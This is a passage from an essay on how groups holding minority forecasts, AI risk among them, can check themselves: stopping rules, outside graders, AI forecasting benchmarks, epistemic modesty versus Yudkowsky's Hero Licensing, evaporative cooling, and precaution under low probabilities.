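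The wording is a bigger problem than the date. The author admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" and asked readers for help. After the break-in at Hugging Face and METR's report on Anthropic, hardly anyone would say that late 2026 feels like mid-2025, so the test will probably never apply. A group that wanted to carry on could always point to something that had changed. A better rule would name a measurement, a threshold and what the group will stop doing.

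A well-written stopping rule can still end work on a true idea. If Wegener's supporters had agreed in 1912 to give up after twenty years, they would have stopped about two decades before physicists studied the magnetism of old rocks. A stopping date can keep people from spending their whole lives on a mistake, but others have to be free to resume the work.

### Outside graders

Kurzweil rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 correct, while Armstrong's volunteers rated about 42 percent correct. An outside grader has less reason to be generous. A group can still influence the result by choosing which claims to submit, so the grader should choose the claims and publish the grading rules before the events occur.

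Until recently, forecasters good enough to compare with were scarce and expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI systems and superforecasters. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

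Half the contest uses questions that software generates from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these in May. The other half uses questions from prediction markets, often about one-off events, which need more judgement. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. But the institute had last polled superforecasters in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The margins of error also overlap, so the institute describes the result as parity.

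A minority group could now ask such a system hundreds of short-range questions, publish its answers beside their own and compare the scores a year later. This comparison would be much harder to dismiss than a score from one of the group's critics. But two of the other leading systems come from xAI and Google DeepMind, which have a stake in forecasts about AI. An AI trained on mostly conventional opinion may also share that opinion's blind spots. And if the 2022 tournament is any guide, good short-range scores wouldn't settle the question that AI pessimists care about most.

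### How much to defer

All these practices take time to produce results, and meanwhile people have to decide how far to trust their own judgement. Gregory Lewis, who was studying the risk of biological catastrophes at the time, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that they should hardly trust it at all when experts disagree with them. He thinks one's own opinion should count no more than any equally capable person's.

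Suppose two people, Adam and Beatrice, are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, and would do better over thousands of trees than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam should therefore say 60 percent too. If he then moves back towards 80 because the leaves look so convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already the reason for his 80. When experts know much more than he does, he should give their views most of the weight.

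Lewis thinks people who reject the experts usually explain why the experts are biased but forget to ask why they themselves would do better. "Most crackpots have a persecution narrative", he writes, so he treats having one as a bad sign. He suggests that someone who thinks she has new evidence should publish it and see whether experts change their minds. He thinks even the best contrarians resemble venture capitalists, who sometimes make a lot of money although most of their investments fail.

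Lewis's test works well on stomach ulcers. A modest doctor in 1983 would have thought Marshall was probably wrong, then changed her mind over the next decade as other researchers found the bacteria and ran trials. Marshall could have been modest too and still done the work. Lewis recommends keeping two estimates, one from your own reading of the evidence and one that takes everyone else into account. Researchers can use the first to guide their exploration, while governments and patients rely on the second. He concedes that most people may be unable to spend their lives on an idea they think is probably wrong.

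Cold fusion exposes a weakness in Lewis's rule. He put the chance that it has ever happened at about one in 100,000, citing the scientific consensus. Yet one of the US government's 18 reviewers in 2004 was convinced by the evidence. If that reviewer was only 50 percent sure and the other 17 gave it no chance, their average would be nearly 3 percent, thousands of times higher than Lewis's figure. The choice of experts can therefore matter more than the averaging. Lewis acknowledges this difficulty, noting that in the early 1940s specialists in explosives would have dismissed the idea of a vastly more powerful bomb, but the physicists building one would not have.

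Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017) argues against deference. It supplements his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which argues that experts are reliable where someone gains by correcting their mistakes, as in a large stock market, and less reliable where nobody does. *Hero Licensing* is an imaginary 2010 conversation between Yudkowsky and a critic called Pat Modesto. Yudkowsky is starting a Harry Potter novel and thinks it has about a 10 percent chance of becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. Pat thinks 0.1 percent would be generous, because Yudkowsky has never written a Harry Potter story before.

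When Pat wants proof that Yudkowsky has the status to attempt something ambitious, Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks the question should be whether the book will be good. Pat can always choose a group of similar people who failed. Pat also warns that being wrong feels just like being right, but the warning applies equally to people who are right, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Treating it as evidence against someone is the reverse of the mistake in the Galileo gambit. Yudkowsky adds that people can practise judging their own confidence and check the results.

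The novel did become the most reviewed. If Yudkowsky had published his 10 percent forecast in 2010, the novel's success would have favoured his forecast over Pat's by 100 to 1. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew how the book had done, and people whose similar hopes failed rarely write dialogues about them.

His argument is stronger for AI. Few institutions gained anything by thinking about AI decades ahead, so Dylan Matthews was wrong to rely on their silence. But the same independence from institutions led Yudkowsky to his 1999 forecast about nanotechnology. Price's reputation trap is an equally plausible explanation of why scientists ignored cold fusion, yet Google's search found no evidence of it. In the chapter *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy people will find broken institutions wherever they look, which he calls "the same as being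 blind".

*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares expert opinion to the stock market, which often misprices companies but is still very hard to beat. An investor needs a lot of research to support one unusual bet, and someone who makes dozens can't research any of them well enough. The essay therefore recommends holding a few dissenting views, researching them thoroughly and arguing for them inside institutions that can correct errors, such as academic journals.

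Samuel Warren Carey, who went from continental drift to an expanding Earth, illustrates well what the essay warns against. Marshall and Warren best illustrate what it recommends, because they kept testing one unpopular idea and publishing the results. However, Lykoudis also went to the journals and the authorities, without success.

The rule also does badly on AI, the case its author had most in mind when complaining that effective altruists had turned from poverty to "essentially science fiction." Many early warners about AI worked outside universities and published on their own websites, but they still predicted the speed of AI progress better than most experts. Working inside institutions makes it more likely that someone will catch a person's mistakes, but it is not a reliable guide to who is right.

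### When the doubters leave

A group can adopt all these practices and still lose the members most likely to use them. Evaporative cooling is the claim that moderates leave after a failure and the remaining members grow more extreme, because when the people with the most doubts leave, the average conviction of the rest rises. The name comes from physics, where a hot drink cools as its fastest molecules escape.

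A group's average confidence can rise after a predicted event fails to happen on time, even if every member becomes less sure. Suppose 50 members are 90 percent confident of a forecast and 50 are 50 percent confident, an average of 70 percent. The median date passes without the event, and all of them revise correctly, to 82 and 33 percent. Then 40 of the doubters leave. The average among the remaining 60 is 74 percent, higher than before the date passed.

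The flying-saucer group of 1954 used to be the main example of a group becoming more committed after a failed prediction, but Kelly's findings have removed most of its value as evidence. They count mainly against the stronger claim that failure makes individual believers more committed. A group's average confidence can also rise because its doubters leave. That explanation doesn't depend on the 1954 group, but the evidence that doubters are the ones who leave is mixed. When the war Jensen predicted didn't start, many believers left, but those who stayed seemed subdued. The peak-oil movement fits better, since some of its best-informed members changed their minds and left. However, others left for personal reasons, and nobody measured how confident members were before and after.

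A group can guard against the effect by keeping a list of everyone who once held the view and polling all of them each year. In the example, polling all 100 original members would give an average of 57 or 58 percent, which would show that confidence had fallen. Some former members won't answer, but even a few replies would give the group views it no longer hears.

### Forecasting and precaution

People who warn of a disaster often say they aren't predicting it. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one reader suggested that the message of *AI 2027* was that transformative AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, about a hundred times the chance most people gave it. The essay's author replied that most people hear "10 percent" as either "it won't happen" or "it will". If so, a campaign about a 10 percent risk leads the public to expect the event and to dismiss later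 warnings if it doesn't come.

Acting on a 10 percent risk can be sensible. Suppose a bridge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing within ten years, and a collapse would cost the town $50 million. Banning heavy lorries from the bridge would cost $1 million and prevent the collapse. The risk costs the town $5 million on average, so the ban is worthwhile even though the bridge would probably have stood without it. The ban would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of collapse fell below 2 percent.

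The same low probability makes it hard to discover that a warning was mistaken. A quiet decade is 90 percent likely if the engineer is right and certain if there is no danger. It would take 22 separate warnings of this kind, all followed by quiet decades, to cut the odds that she is right by a factor of ten. Someone warning about human extinction cannot build up a record of separate cases, because there is only one planet to observe.

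Precaution can become an excuse for a failed forecast. Tetlock's experts said they had "made the right mistake", and a Scientific American writer defended Simmons's oil forecast in the same way. Precautions can also be expensive, like the Y2K repairs, or cruel, like Ehrlich's wish to withhold food from India. A forecaster who means her warning as a precaution should say so at the start, give a probability, and state how low it would have to fall before she stopped recommending the precaution.

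She also needs evidence that could bring the probability down to that level. Suppose, as before, that inspectors would find snapped wires 80 percent of the time if the cables were failing and 10 percent of the time if they weren't. If they find none, the chance of collapse falls from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. A second independent inspection with the same result would lower it to about 0.5 percent, and the town could let the lorries back on. People worried about AI have found few tests as informative. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, resolving one of the best questions the two sides could find would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between them.
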